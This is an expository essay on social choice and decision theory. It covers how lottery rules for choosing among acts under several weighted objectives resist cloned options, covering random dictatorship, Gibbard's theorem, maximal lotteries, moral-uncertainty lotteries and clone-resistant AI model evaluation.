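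Whoever supplies the demonstrations can still influence the result. In the simplest of these tasks, a car stuck between two hills, the experimenter produced all 901 demonstrations by hand. But to triple an act's base probability, someone has to perform it about three times as often, which is more work than adding two near-duplicate options to a menu.

Another possible base is the output of a generative model, a program that has learned to produce text or other data resembling its training examples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from such a model, given suitable conditions, as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt that this has much advantage over using the model alone. In this design, repeated answers are evidence of an act's base probability. If the agent draws 1,000 answers and 300 of them propose the same act, that act has a base probability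 of about 0.3. Removing the repeats would replace the model's distribution with a uniform one over labels. The repeats don't show whether the model's distribution is a good base.

### When the agent chooses its own base

In the economic theory of *rational inattention*, the base distribution is part of the agent's own best strategy. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider an agent who is unsure what each option will pay. Before choosing, it can investigate in any way it likes, at a cost proportional to how much it reduces its uncertainty, measured by entropy. If T is the cost per unit of information and vᵢ is the actual payoff of option i, the best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

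p(i) = bᵢ × exp(vᵢ/T) / (b₁ × exp(v₁/T) + … + bₙ × exp(vₙ/T)).

Here bᵢ is the overall probability of choosing i, averaged over everything the agent thinks might be the case. The agent selects these base probabilities to maximise the expected value of

T × ln(b₁ × exp(v₁/T) + … + bₙ × exp(vₙ/T)).

Suppose the agent knows in advance that options 1 and 2 will pay the same amount, but not what that amount is. In every possible case their two terms add up to (b₁ + b₂) × exp(v₁/T), so only the sum of their base probabilities matters, and the problem is the same as if the menu contained only one of them. Matějka and McKay prove that adding a duplicate doesn't change the probabilities of the other options, and that the agent can divide the probability between the duplicates in any way.

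The result extends to partial similarity. In one of their examples, a traveller can take a train that pays 1/2 or one of two buses. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which pays 1, or slow, which pays 0. If information is free, the traveller takes the train only when both buses are slow. This happens half the time if the buses always run at the same speed, a quarter of the time if their speeds are independent, and never if one is always fast when the other is slow. Adding the second bus therefore reduces the train's probability by the probability that the second bus is fast and the first is slow.

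This protection depends on what the agent knows before it investigates. If it can't tell any of the options apart in advance, Matějka and McKay show that the best base is uniform and the formula becomes ordinary softmax. An assistant that sees three rooms as three unfamiliar entries will treat them as three options, even if a phone call would reveal that they are identical. The result also depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other cost measures, and for a given set of prior beliefs, the choice probabilities can match those of any model that adds random noise to utility.

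Someone who cannot gain from adding duplicates may still gain from adding a different type of option. Matějka and McKay describe an agent who is fairly confident that a risky option will yield nothing, so it takes a safe option without investigating. They then add a third option that would bring a large gain if the agent's belief is right and an equally large loss if it is wrong. The agent now has reason to investigate, and it sometimes finds that the risky option is good and chooses it. Adding the third option has raised the risky option's probability from zero. In a random utility model, by contrast, adding an option cannot raise the probability of any existing option.

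Peterson's defenders can use only part of this theory. An inattentive agent chooses by lottery because it doesn't know which option is best and finding out takes effort. If it already knows the payoffs, it takes the best option, whereas an agent that follows the weighted force rule uses a lottery even when it knows everything about the patients.

### From copies to categories

All of these rules depend on a judgement about which options belong together or how much base probability each should have. Someone who can influence that judgement can change the resulting probabilities without adding any copies.

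Suppose the hospital's menu contains A, B and the compromise C, with forces of 6, 4 and 7, and each kind of act has the force of its best variant. If the three options count as three kinds, B's probability is 4/17, or 0.24. B's backer might argue that A and C are one kind, "the sickest patient gets immediate attention". The merged kind has force 7, so B's probability rises to 4/11, or 0.36. If the backer also persuades the hospital that treating the longest-waiting patient in the clinic and treating that patient on the ward are two kinds of act, each with force 4, the probability of treating that patient first rises to 8/15, or 0.53. The backer can make both changes without saying anything false about a patient or exactly copying an existing kind.

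A designer cannot settle the matter by observing the agent's choices. Gul and colleagues infer attributes from choices, which works for an economist who wants to describe a traveller. But a designer who is still building an agent has no choices to observe, and studying an existing agent that follows the Luce rule would suggest that every entry has its own attribute. That describes the agent accurately, but it would preserve the fault the designer wants to remove.

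A rule that grouped only exact duplicates would group the three identical rooms together, but a backer could avoid this by making one patient wait a few seconds longer in each successive room. If the rule grouped similar options instead, people would then argue about how to measure similarity.

One advantage of a base distribution is that its probabilities add up, so the base probability of "the sickest patient gets immediate attention" is the sum of those for A and C, however the acts are grouped. Any disagreement is then about the numbers, which people can check if they accept the same records of past practice. If they disagree instead about what makes acts similar, they may have no common evidence.

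Categories are still easier to protect than entries. A hospital may produce thousands of menus a day but needs only a short list of kinds of act, which it can publish and review before anyone knows which patients will be affected. A manipulator would have to get a new category past the reviewers instead of adding an entry to a menu. But an unfamiliar act may not fit any listed category, and where the reviewers put it can matter more than any judgement about its merits.

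### When variants deserve separate weight

So far the variants have differed in ways that matter to nobody. Suppose instead that the doctor can see only one patient, either the sickest or one of three others who have waited equally long. Seeing the sickest patient is A, which again has force 6. The three versions of B again have force 4 each, but each now helps a different person.

| Rule | Sickest patient | Each long-waiting patient |
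|---|---|---|
| Original case with one long-waiting patient | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Three long-waiting patients, each option counted separately | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Three long-waiting patients, grouped as one kind | 0.600 | 0.133 |

The argument for counting the patients separately is that each has their own claim to be seen, which doesn't weaken because someone else has an equally good one. When all four options count, the arrival of two more patients reduces everyone's chance by the same proportion. When the three long-waiting patients are grouped, the sickest patient's chance stays the same and only theirs fall. Grouping three identical rooms raises no similar complaint, because all three would serve the same person.

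One argument for grouping is that choosing B relieves one long wait, however many people have waited, so waiting time should not have more influence than before. The sickest patient could reasonably object to losing almost half their chance because two people with less serious conditions arrived. If 149 people were waiting, counting them separately would leave the sickest patient with a 1 per cent chance.

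Supporters of separate counting can reply that the problem lies in the forces. If the sickest patient will die without a doctor and the others will only be bored for another hour, forces of 6 and 4 are much too close. But under any fixed positive forces, a long enough queue will still outweigh the most urgent case. Someone who thinks that no number of minor claims should outweigh an urgent one has a reason to group the minor claims or exclude them from the lottery.

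Grouping looks much worse when the claims are equally serious. Suppose 150 patients each need the only dose of a drug to survive, and one of them is on the east ward while the rest are on the west ward. A lottery that first draws a ward and then a patient on that ward gives the patient on the east ward a chance of 1 in 2 and each of the others a chance of 1 in 298. The wards have nothing to do with anyone's claim, so each patient should have a chance of 1 in 150.

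These cases differ from a choice about how many people to save at once. If a single dose could save all 149 patients on the west ward, the strength of that option would already reflect their number, so listing it 149 times would count the same lives again. When each option saves a different person, listing all of them counts each person only once.

A base distribution can count each patient's claim separately without giving extra probability to duplicate options. The hospital could give each of its four patients a base probability of 1/4, and divide each patient's share among the rooms where the doctor could see them. Listing three rooms for one patient would then leave every patient's chance unchanged, while adding two more patients would reduce everyone's chance in proportion. If the hospital prefers to group the three patients who have the same claim, it could give the sickest patient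 a base probability of 1/2 and each of the other three 1/6, which restores the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.133. The formula works equally well with either base, so the hospital has to decide on moral grounds whether a patient's chance should depend on how many others have the same claim.

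## Clone-proof rules and the lottery over objectives

Nested rules and base distributions resist copies only if someone first decides which options belong together. Voting theorists have found rules that don't need this decision because they use only the voters' rankings. To apply them here, we again treat each objective as a voter and each act as a candidate, but now we also give each voter a weight. In the hospital example, medical need has weight 6 and ranks option A (sickest first) above option B (longest-waiting first), while waiting time has weight 4 and the opposite ranking.

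Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest a similar approach for AI systems, in which ethical principles are the voters and a system's possible answers are the candidates. They note that philosophers of science have treated theoretical virtues as voters that rank scientific theories. They also expect clones to matter for chatbots, because two possible answers may often be very similar.

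### Independence of clones

Tideman's 1987 criterion, independence of clones, sets two conditions for a ballot that contains a set of clones:

1. A clone wins if and only if some member of the set wins after one member leaves the ballot.
2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate also wins after any one clone leaves the ballot.

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify the criterion with a spatial picture. If all voters see several candidates as standing in the same place, no voter will rank anyone else between them. A good rule should choose among places regardless of how many candidates stand at each. The criterion does not determine which clone should win.

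Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to a decision-theory condition that Arrow and Hurwicz published in 1972. They also give a version for lotteries, in which adding clones of an option must not change the probability of any option outside the clone set. Since probabilities add up to one, the clone set's total probability must stay the same too. A rule that meets this condition is clone-proof.

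To see how some well-known voting rules behave, suppose medical need has two parts, survival and recovery, each with weight 3. The hospital can treat the sickest patient in either of two rooms with heart monitors (A₁ and A₂), and the longest-waiting patient in a warm room (B₁) or a cold one (B₂).

| Objective | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 3 | A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂ |
| Recovery | 3 | A₂, A₁, B₁, B₂ |
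| Waiting | 4 | B₁, B₂, A₁, A₂ |

The next table shows which kind of act wins on three menus.

| Menu | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, B₁ | A | A | A | A |
| A₁, A₂, B₁ | B | A | A | A |
| A₁, B₁, B₂ | A | B | A | A |

Plurality fails on the second menu, where A₁ and A₂ split the votes for A, and the Borda rule fails on the third. Every objective ranks the cold room just below the warm one, so adding the cold room gives B₁ an extra point from each vote, and B₁ beats A₁ by 14 points to 12. Nobody has a reason to use the cold room while the warm one is free, but adding it to the menu changes which patient the doctor sees first.

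Instant runoff repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes its votes to each voter's next choice, until one option has a majority. On the second menu, A₁ and A₂ tie for last place. Whichever one drops out, its votes go to the other, which then beats B₁ by 6 to 4. Tideman's proof generalises this, since a dropped clone's votes always pass to another clone as long as one remains. Freeman and colleagues show that instant runoff is the only rule that satisfies an independence-of-clones property among runoff rules that score the options in each round. Its main drawback is that it can drop an option that would beat every rival head to head.

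Ranked pairs, which Tideman introduced in the same paper, always elects such an option. It compares the options in pairs and accepts the results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Tideman left open whether the rule was independent of clones when majorities were tied. Zavist and Tideman found that it was not, using an election with nine voters and seven candidates in which ten pairs tied for the largest majority. One candidate could win under some ways of breaking the ties, but not after a clone of another candidate was removed. The rule is completely independent of clones if a single voter's ranking settles all ties.

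Under these rules, adding copies doesn't change the hospital's choice, but that choice is always A, so the lighter objective never decides anything. Unlike some lotteries, these rules also can't guarantee that two groups of voters who would each choose the same outcome will choose it when they vote together, as one would expect. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves that, under a few mild conditions, no rule without lotteries can guarantee this and also be clone-proof.

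### Drawing one objective at random

Random dictatorship satisfies both requirements. It draws one objective with a probability proportional to its weight and takes the option that this objective ranks first. If no objective has a tie for first place,

p(a) = (total weight of the objectives that rank a first) / (total weight of all objectives).

To prove that this rule is clone-proof, suppose a set K of clones replaces option b on the menu, and consider any one objective.

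1. If the objective ranked b first before, it now ranks one of the clones first, because they occupy b's place in the ranking.
2. If it ranked some other option x first, x is still first, because the clones stand where b stood, below x.
3. The objectives that now lead to a member of K are therefore exactly those that led to b, and their total weight is the same. So K has the probability that b had, and every other option keeps its own.

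In the hospital, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the same as under the weighted force rule. Adding a cold room for B leaves the warm room with the whole 0.4. Adding 148 more rooms, each a little worse than the last, leaves A at 0.6, whereas the weighted force rule would reduce it to 0.01. B's backer therefore has no reason to pay for a copy.

The proof does not require the added options to be adjacent in every ranking. A new variant changes the lottery only if some objective ranks it first, and it changes the total probability of a kind of act only if that objective previously ranked a different kind first. But random dictatorship does not satisfy composition-consistency, a stronger condition that also determines how probability is divided among the clones.

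The agent has to draw one objective at the start and use that ranking for the whole decision. A's probability is then 0.6 however the options are arranged into a series of two-entry lotteries. If the agent draws a new objective at each stage, A's probability depends on the arrangement, as it did under the weighted force rule. The rule also doesn't protect against omissions. If someone leaves A off the menu, need's weight goes to B, which then has a probability of 1.

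### Gibbard's theorem

Whoever supplies an objective's ranking can misreport it. The ranking for the hospital's waiting objective might come from a part of the assistant that developers trained only to shorten waits, and that training could favour false rankings just as it could favour copies. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which lottery rules are *strategy-proof*. Under such a rule, voters can never raise their expected utility by misreporting their rankings, whatever utilities underlie their true rankings.

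Random dictatorship is strategy-proof because a voter's ranking affects the outcome only if the draw selects that voter, and in that case the voter does best by having ranked their true favourite first.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of *unilateral* and *duple* rules. Under a unilateral rule, only one voter's ranking can affect the outcome. A duple rule always chooses from a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and a strategy-proof rule never chooses an option that every voter ranks below the same other option, then the rule must be a random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

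A strategy-proof rule need not be clone-proof. One of Gibbard's example rules draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. If the hat holds only A and B, and voters prefer A by 6 to 4, A always wins. If it holds A and three versions of B, A is one of the two options drawn only half the time, so the probability that some version of B wins rises from 0 to 1/2.

Gibbard considered his theorem bad news, because he thought all these mixtures were badly flawed ways for a community to make decisions. Later work avoids the result by using a weaker test. Gibbard counts a false ranking as successful if it helps under at least one set of utilities that fits the true ranking, while the weaker test counts it only if it helps under all of them. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) describes a large class of rules that pass the weaker test, including some that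 always elect any option that beats every rival head-to-head.

### Compromises and strength of preference

Random dictatorship never chooses an option that every objective ranks second, however good it is. The hospital's compromise C, which is right to degree 0.7 on both need and waiting, has a probability of 7/17 under the weighted force rule and 0 under random dictatorship. The lottery between A and B averages 0.6 on need and 0.4 on waiting, so always choosing C would be better on both objectives.

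Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a case with the same structure. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. You can block either shaft against a flood, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others. If you block neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. You divide your credence equally between Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals have the same moral status, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life here counts for a quarter of a giraffe's.

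| Act | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Equal lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft has values of 18 and 9 when calculated from the numbers of survivors, but Kaczmarek and colleagues' table lists 16 and 8. With either pair, this act ranks second on both views, so a lottery over the two views never selects it, even though it scores higher than that lottery on both. A second corollary of Gibbard's theorem shows that this problem is hard to avoid. With at least three options, a strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery every voter would exchange for another must be an ordinary dictatorship, in which one voter has all the power.

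The rule also ignores how strongly an objective favours its first choice. Suppose the two patients are almost equally ill, so that B is right to degree 0.95 on need, while waiting still favours B completely. The forces are now 6 for A and 0.95 × 6 + 4 = 9.7 for B, so the weighted force rule gives B a probability of 0.62, while random dictatorship still gives it 0.4. But under random dictatorship nobody can gain by exaggerating the strength of a preference, and the agent still needs weights for the objectives but not the common scale for degrees of rightness that Bader criticised.

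### Ties that do not count copies

Choosing uniformly among the options tied for first place on the drawn objective brings the cloning effect back. Suppose the hospital adds a third objective, cost, with weight 10, which raises the total weight to 20, and that A and all versions of B cost the same. With one room for B, uniform tie-breaking gives A a probability of 6/20 + 10/20 × 1/2 = 0.55. With three identical rooms for B, A has a one in four chance when cost is drawn, and its overall probability falls to 0.425.

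It is better to let another objective break the tie. Tideman proposed a procedure of this kind for approval voting, where voters name all the candidates they find acceptable: the voters are put in random order, and each in turn removes the tied candidates they do not approve of, unless that would leave none. For full rankings, the equivalent rule is *random serial dictatorship*. In the hospital example, if the agent draws cost first, it then draws need or waiting, in proportion to their weights. A's overall probability is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, however many rooms there are. The agent chooses uniformly only among options that no objective distinguishes, such as three identical rooms for B.

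Such options count as duplicates here, but people may still think of them as different acts. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, discusses the case where every voter is indifferent between two candidates. If only those two remain, each gets half of the available probability. If three clones replace one of them, the other's share falls to a quarter. A hospital that objects to this result must have left something it cares about off its list of objectives.

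Random serial dictatorship can also produce a lottery that every voter likes less than some other lottery. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example with four voters and four options, a, b, c and d. The rule gives a and b probabilities of 5/12 each and c and d 1/12 each, but all four voters would prefer an equal lottery between a and b, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. The rule chooses c, for example, when the first voter drawn is indifferent between a and c and the second prefers c to a. According to the paper's main theorem, no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties can avoid this flaw and remain strategy-proof, even by the weaker test, if it treats all voters and all options alike and there are at least four of each.

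### Splitting objectives instead of acts

Someone who can't gain by copying acts may try to copy objectives. Under random dictatorship, dividing an objective's weight among its parts doesn't change any act's probability if the parts have the same favourite. Splitting need, which has a weight of 6, into survival and recovery with weights of 3 each leaves A's probability at 0.6. Giving each part the full weight of 6 raises it to 12/16, or 0.75.

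The arithmetic is the same as for copies of acts under the weighted force rule. If B's backer persuades the hospital to list waiting time separately for each of 14 wards, with weight 4 for each, B's probability rises to 56/62, or about 0.90, as it did with fourteen copies of B. Voting theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can benefit by taking part several times under different accounts. Conitzer and colleagues note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a meeting where everyone can see who raises a hand. Random dictatorship is not false-name-proof, because each extra ballot gives the voter another chance of being drawn.

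Requiring the parts to share the original weight prevents this, but the choice of parts can still matter. Suppose need consists of survival, with weight 5, and comfort, with weight 1, and the longest-waiting patient is in more discomfort. If need is a single objective, it ranks A first and A's probability is 0.6. If it is split in two, survival favours A and comfort favours B, so A's probability falls to 0.5. B's backer therefore has a reason to argue for the split, and may be right, since the single ranking hid a consideration in favour of B. The hospital should still settle the list of objectives in advance, like the list of kinds of act.

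Different versions of the same kind of act may also rank highest under different parts. In the example with two monitored rooms, survival leads to A₁ and recovery to A₂, each with probability 0.3. The total probability of A is still 0.6, whereas plurality voting would have chosen B.

### Lotteries over moral theories

People who don't know which moral theory is true face the same problem, with theories in place of objectives, and credences (degrees of belief) in place of weights. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes that they draw a theory at random in proportion to their credences and follow it. In its example, someone has a credence of 1 per cent in Kantian ethics, 30.42 per cent in average utilitarianism and 68.58 per cent in total utilitarianism. They divide the range from 0 to 100 among the theories in that order, in proportion to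 their credences. They then draw 31, which falls in the range for average utilitarianism, so they follow that theory until the next draw.

The model is claimed to solve the problem of "theory-individuation", which is the problem of what counts as one theory and what counts as two. The problem is clearest for the rule of following the theory one finds most likely. Suppose someone has 55 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 45 per cent in Kantian ethics. If they then distinguish two versions of utilitarianism and give each 27.5 per cent, Kantian ethics becomes the most likely single theory, although their total credence in utilitarianism hasn't changed. Under the lottery, the chance of following some version of utilitarianism is 55 per cent either way.

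This kind of splitting is harmless because the parts share the original weight. The claim therefore holds only for people who divide the credence they already had. If someone gives two theories 50 per cent each, splits one into two versions and then spreads credence evenly over all three, the chance of following a version of the split theory rises to two thirds.

According to the post, another advantage of the model is that it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake according to different theories. The drawback, which the post also mentions, is that the lottery may select a theory that has little at stake in a choice while another has a great deal. A commenter gives the example of an act that is worth 5 on average utilitarianism and −100 on total utilitarianism, compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0 on both. With equal credences in the two theories, the lottery selects the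 act half the time. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person who has a credence of 10 per cent in a theory on which they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. They think this person should not push him, but a lottery over the two theories would select pushing him one time in ten. They propose imagining a representative for each theory and working out what the representatives would agree on if they could bargain.

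Another commenter on the sortition post objects to repeated draws. Suppose that one of two envelopes contains 10 dollars, that your credences are 55 and 45 per cent, and that you have a hundred chances to pay a dollar to switch envelopes. If you follow a new draw each time, you will switch about 50 times, spending about 50 dollars to win at most 10. In moral cases, each switch could involve a small wrong that every theory condemns. A second reader replies that the stakes of moral choices change between occasions, so the envelopes may be a poor comparison. Still, the post allows a new draw whenever credences change, so an agent that dislikes a result could change its credences slightly and draw again.

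The agent could also draw a random mixture of theories instead of a single theory. Each theory's scores for the options define a point in space. The agent picks a point uniformly from the region that these points enclose, then takes the option with the highest score there. If the region has some volume, a near-copy of one theory barely changes it, so the probabilities barely change. With few theories, the region may have no volume, and a near-copy can then change the probabilities substantially. Suppose one theory gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and another does the reverse. The region is the line segment between the two points, and the agent chooses each option with probability one half. A near-copy of the first theory can turn the segment into a thin triangle that is widest at the end where A scores highest, which raises A's probability to about three quarters.

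## Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries compare the options in pairs using every objective's ranking of each pair, whereas random dictatorship uses only the top of one objective's ranking. Brandl and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras and a more detailed 1984 study by Peter Fishburn. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered them.

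### From pairwise comparisons to a lottery

Suppose the hospital has a third option, D, which is to see the patient with the quickest case first. It also has three equally weighted objectives, which rank the options as follows.

| Objective | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Need | A, B, D |
| Waiting | B, D, A |
| Cost | D, A, B |

The construction has three steps.

1. For each pair of options, calculate the *majority margin*: the share of the total weight that prefers the first option, minus the share that prefers the second. Need and cost prefer A to B, and waiting prefers B to A, so the margin of A over B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An objective that is indifferent counts for neither side.
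2. Write the margins in a table and treat them as payoffs in a game. Two players each pick an option, and the row player receives the margin of their option over the other player's. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both choose from the same list.
3. Find a lottery with which the row player never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks. Such a lottery is maximal.

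| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **D** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

If M(a, x) is the margin of a over x, a lottery p is maximal when, for every option x on the menu,

p(a₁) × M(a₁, x) + … + p(aₙ) × M(aₙ, x) ≥ 0.

In the example, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. To avoid losing to A, the lottery must choose D at least as often as B. To avoid losing to B, it must choose A at least as often as D, and to avoid losing to D, it must choose B at least as often as A. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so each is 1/3.

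When the margins in such a cycle differ, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 0.1, B beats D by 0.3 and D beats A by 0.2, the probabilities are 0.3/0.6 for A, 0.2/0.6 for B and 0.1/0.6 for D.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every menu has at least one maximal lottery, and linear programming can find one quickly. The lottery is unique if the number of equally weighted voters is odd, and almost always unique otherwise. If one option beats every other in pairwise comparison, it has probability 1. Maximal lotteries therefore randomize less than random dictatorship does. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and preferences of a type common in political science, an option that beat every other existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with 50. Even on menus of up to 30 options,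 the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average.

### Adding a clone

Now suppose the longest-waiting patient can go into a warm room (B₁) or a cold one (B₂). Both versions take B's place in every ranking. B₁ ranks above B₂ on need and waiting, but below it on cost, because a cold room saves on heating.

The lottery that gives A, B₁ and D one third each still breaks even against each of them. Against B₂, A and B₁ each win by 1/3 and D loses by 1/3, so the lottery wins by 1/9 on average. It is therefore maximal, and with three equally weighted objectives it is the only maximal lottery. B's kind probability is still one third, and all of it goes to B₁, the warm room, which a majority prefers to B₂. A Luce rule with equal weights would raise B's kind probability to one half.

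If the two rooms were identical, the margin between them would be zero, and the hospital could split the one-third probability between them in any way. Ties therefore do not bring back the cloning effect, although they do under random dictatorship when it breaks them uniformly.

### Dividing probability among clones

Independence of clones would allow the rule to give B's third to either room. *Composition-consistency* also determines how that third is divided. It requires the clones together to have the probability that a single representative would have on the shorter menu, and each clone's share of that total to equal the probability it would have if the clones were the whole menu.

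Brandl and colleagues give a small example that random dictatorship fails. With six voters, it looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b′, b |
| 1 | a, b, b′ |
| 3 | b, b′, a |

The clones are b and b′. On a menu of a and b, random dictatorship gives each a probability of 1/2. On a menu of b and b′, it gives b 2/3 and b′ 1/3. Composition-consistency therefore requires probabilities of 1/2 for a, 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for b, and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for b′. But on the full menu, random dictatorship gives b 1/2 and b′ nothing, because nobody ranks b′ first. The two voters who prefer b′ to b don't affect how probability is split between the clones, since both rank a first.

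The division matters to anyone who cares which clone wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) show in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* how this allows strategic nomination even under a rule that is independent of clones. In their example, 12 voters rank two clones, a₁ and a₂, and two other candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
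| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

If only a₂, b and c stand, instant runoff elects a₂. If a₁ also stands, a₂ has the fewest first places and drops out, c drops out next, and a₁ wins. The winner comes from the same clone set both times, as independence of clones requires, but a₂ now loses to a₁ even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁.

A composition-consistent rule would first choose among the clone sets and then let all 12 voters choose between a₁ and a₂, so the nomination would achieve nothing. The maximal lottery gives a₂ a probability of 1/2, c 1/3, b 1/6 and a₁ 0, while random dictatorship gives a₁ 3/12 and a₂ 2/12.

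Berker and colleagues show that several rules that are independent of clones, including instant runoff and Schulze's method, are not composition-consistent. Ranked pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed voter's ranking settles all ties, but this gives that voter a special role. They also describe an efficient way to make any rule that treats all candidates alike composition-consistent. Their method arranges the clone sets, which can be nested, in a tree and applies the rule at each level until it reaches a single candidate.

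Berker and colleagues see a second advantage in this procedure: candidates can more easily tell that running is safe. Under a rule that is merely independent of clones, a candidate may still withdraw for fear of hurting an ally. This might help explain why American parties hold primaries before some instant-runoff elections, even though nominating several candidates would not reduce the party's chance of winning. Berker and colleagues prove that, if candidates' preferences about who wins follow the clone structure, independence of clones already makes running the best choice whatever others do. Composition-consistent rules that use the tree can also make this obvious in a formal sense, meaning that candidates can see it without reasoning through every case.

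This second advantage matters less when software generates the options, because there are no candidates who might withdraw out of fear. The first advantage still applies, for example in votes on drafts of a text. Berker and colleagues note that anyone can submit a slightly altered copy in such votes.

### The only rule that meets both conditions

The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues, published in *Econometrica* in 2016, is that the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both composition-consistency and *population-consistency*, given a few background assumptions. Composition-consistency prevents a planner from changing the result by adding variants. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, they also choose it when they vote together, so a planner cannot change the result by dividing the electorate.

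Maximal lotteries meet both conditions. When two groups merge, each new margin is a weighted average of the two old ones, so a lottery that doesn't lose to any option in either group won't lose to any in the merged group. For composition-consistency, suppose we divide b's probability among its clones using a maximal lottery for the clone set alone. Against an outside option, the clones do as well as b did, because they all have the same margins against it. Against one of the clones, the outside options do as well as they did against b, and the other clones don't lose on average.

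It is harder to prove that no other rule meets both conditions. Brandl and colleagues begin with menus of two options, for which many rules are population-consistent. These range from majority rule to the proportional lottery of random dictatorship. Composition-consistency excludes all of them except majority rule, and the hospital's compromise C shows why.

The options rank A, C, B by need, which has weight 0.6, and B, C, A by waiting, which has weight 0.4. C is next to both A and B in each ranking, so B and C form a clone set, and so do A and C. Suppose a rule chooses proportionally between any two options. If we treat B and C as clones, A has a probability of 0.6. If we treat A and C as clones, the pair has a probability of 0.6 and A gets 0.6 of that, or 0.36. A can't have both probabilities. In general, a probability f would have to equal f × f, which is true only of 0 and 1. Except in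 exact ties, the rule must therefore choose one option of a pair with certainty. If it also respects unanimous votes and is population-consistent, that option must be the one the majority prefers.

For larger menus, Brandl and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that a rule meeting both conditions sometimes selects a lottery that is not maximal. From this case they construct a region of possible electorates in which the rule selects an even lottery over the same two or more options. The region includes electorates where one option beats every other, and they show that the rule must also select that option with certainty in those electorates. The rule would then allow several lotteries throughout part of the region, which contradicts a background assumption that such ties are rare. They show separately that the rule must allow every maximal lottery.

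In another version of the theorem, the rule only has to be clone-proof, but an option that loses to no other must be an acceptable choice. Random dictatorship meets every condition in this version except the last.

In June 2026, Brandl and Brandt proved a version of the theorem in a more standard setting. The original describes an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking, while the new version counts individual voters. The new version also allows irrational probabilities and needs a weaker continuity assumption, which says roughly that a small group of voters can break a tie but cannot overrule an overwhelmingly large group. It replaces the assumption that ties are rare with a requirement that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie.

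The new paper also shows that the theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible options. If the number of possible options is fixed at five or more, some other rule meets both conditions and sometimes allows lotteries that are not maximal, though any such rule must stay approximately within the set of maximal lotteries. It is not known whether the theorem still holds if copying the entire electorate is allowed to change the result.

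### Robust lotteries for comparing AI models

Researchers have also applied maximal lotteries to AI evaluation, where developers can crowd a leaderboard with slightly different versions of one model. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommends maximal lotteries partly because they resist clones. The options are AI models, and the margins come from people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A model drawn from the maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any fixed competitor.

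Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, note that the result can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If English speakers have 49 per cent of the weight, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 probabilities of about 0.495 each, but if they have 51 per cent, it gives model 1 probability 1.

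Their *robust lottery* allows for uncertainty about the groups' weights. The analyst chooses a number ρ, the fraction of the total weight that might belong to different groups than in the data. The robust lottery has the best average margin against its strongest opponent under the least favourable weights within that range. At ρ = 0 it is the maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it is the lottery with the best result in its worst-performing group.

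The robust lottery also resists a wider range of variants. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding *weak clones*, variants that do no better than the original against any opponent, leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, because moving a variant's probability to the original can only improve the lottery. A weak clone need not be next to the original in voters' rankings. For example, it can be an outdated version that loses to competitors the original beats. The result does not cover a variant that does better than the original against even one opponent. Robust lotteries lose population-consistency when there are three or more models, because the least favourable weights can change when groups merge.

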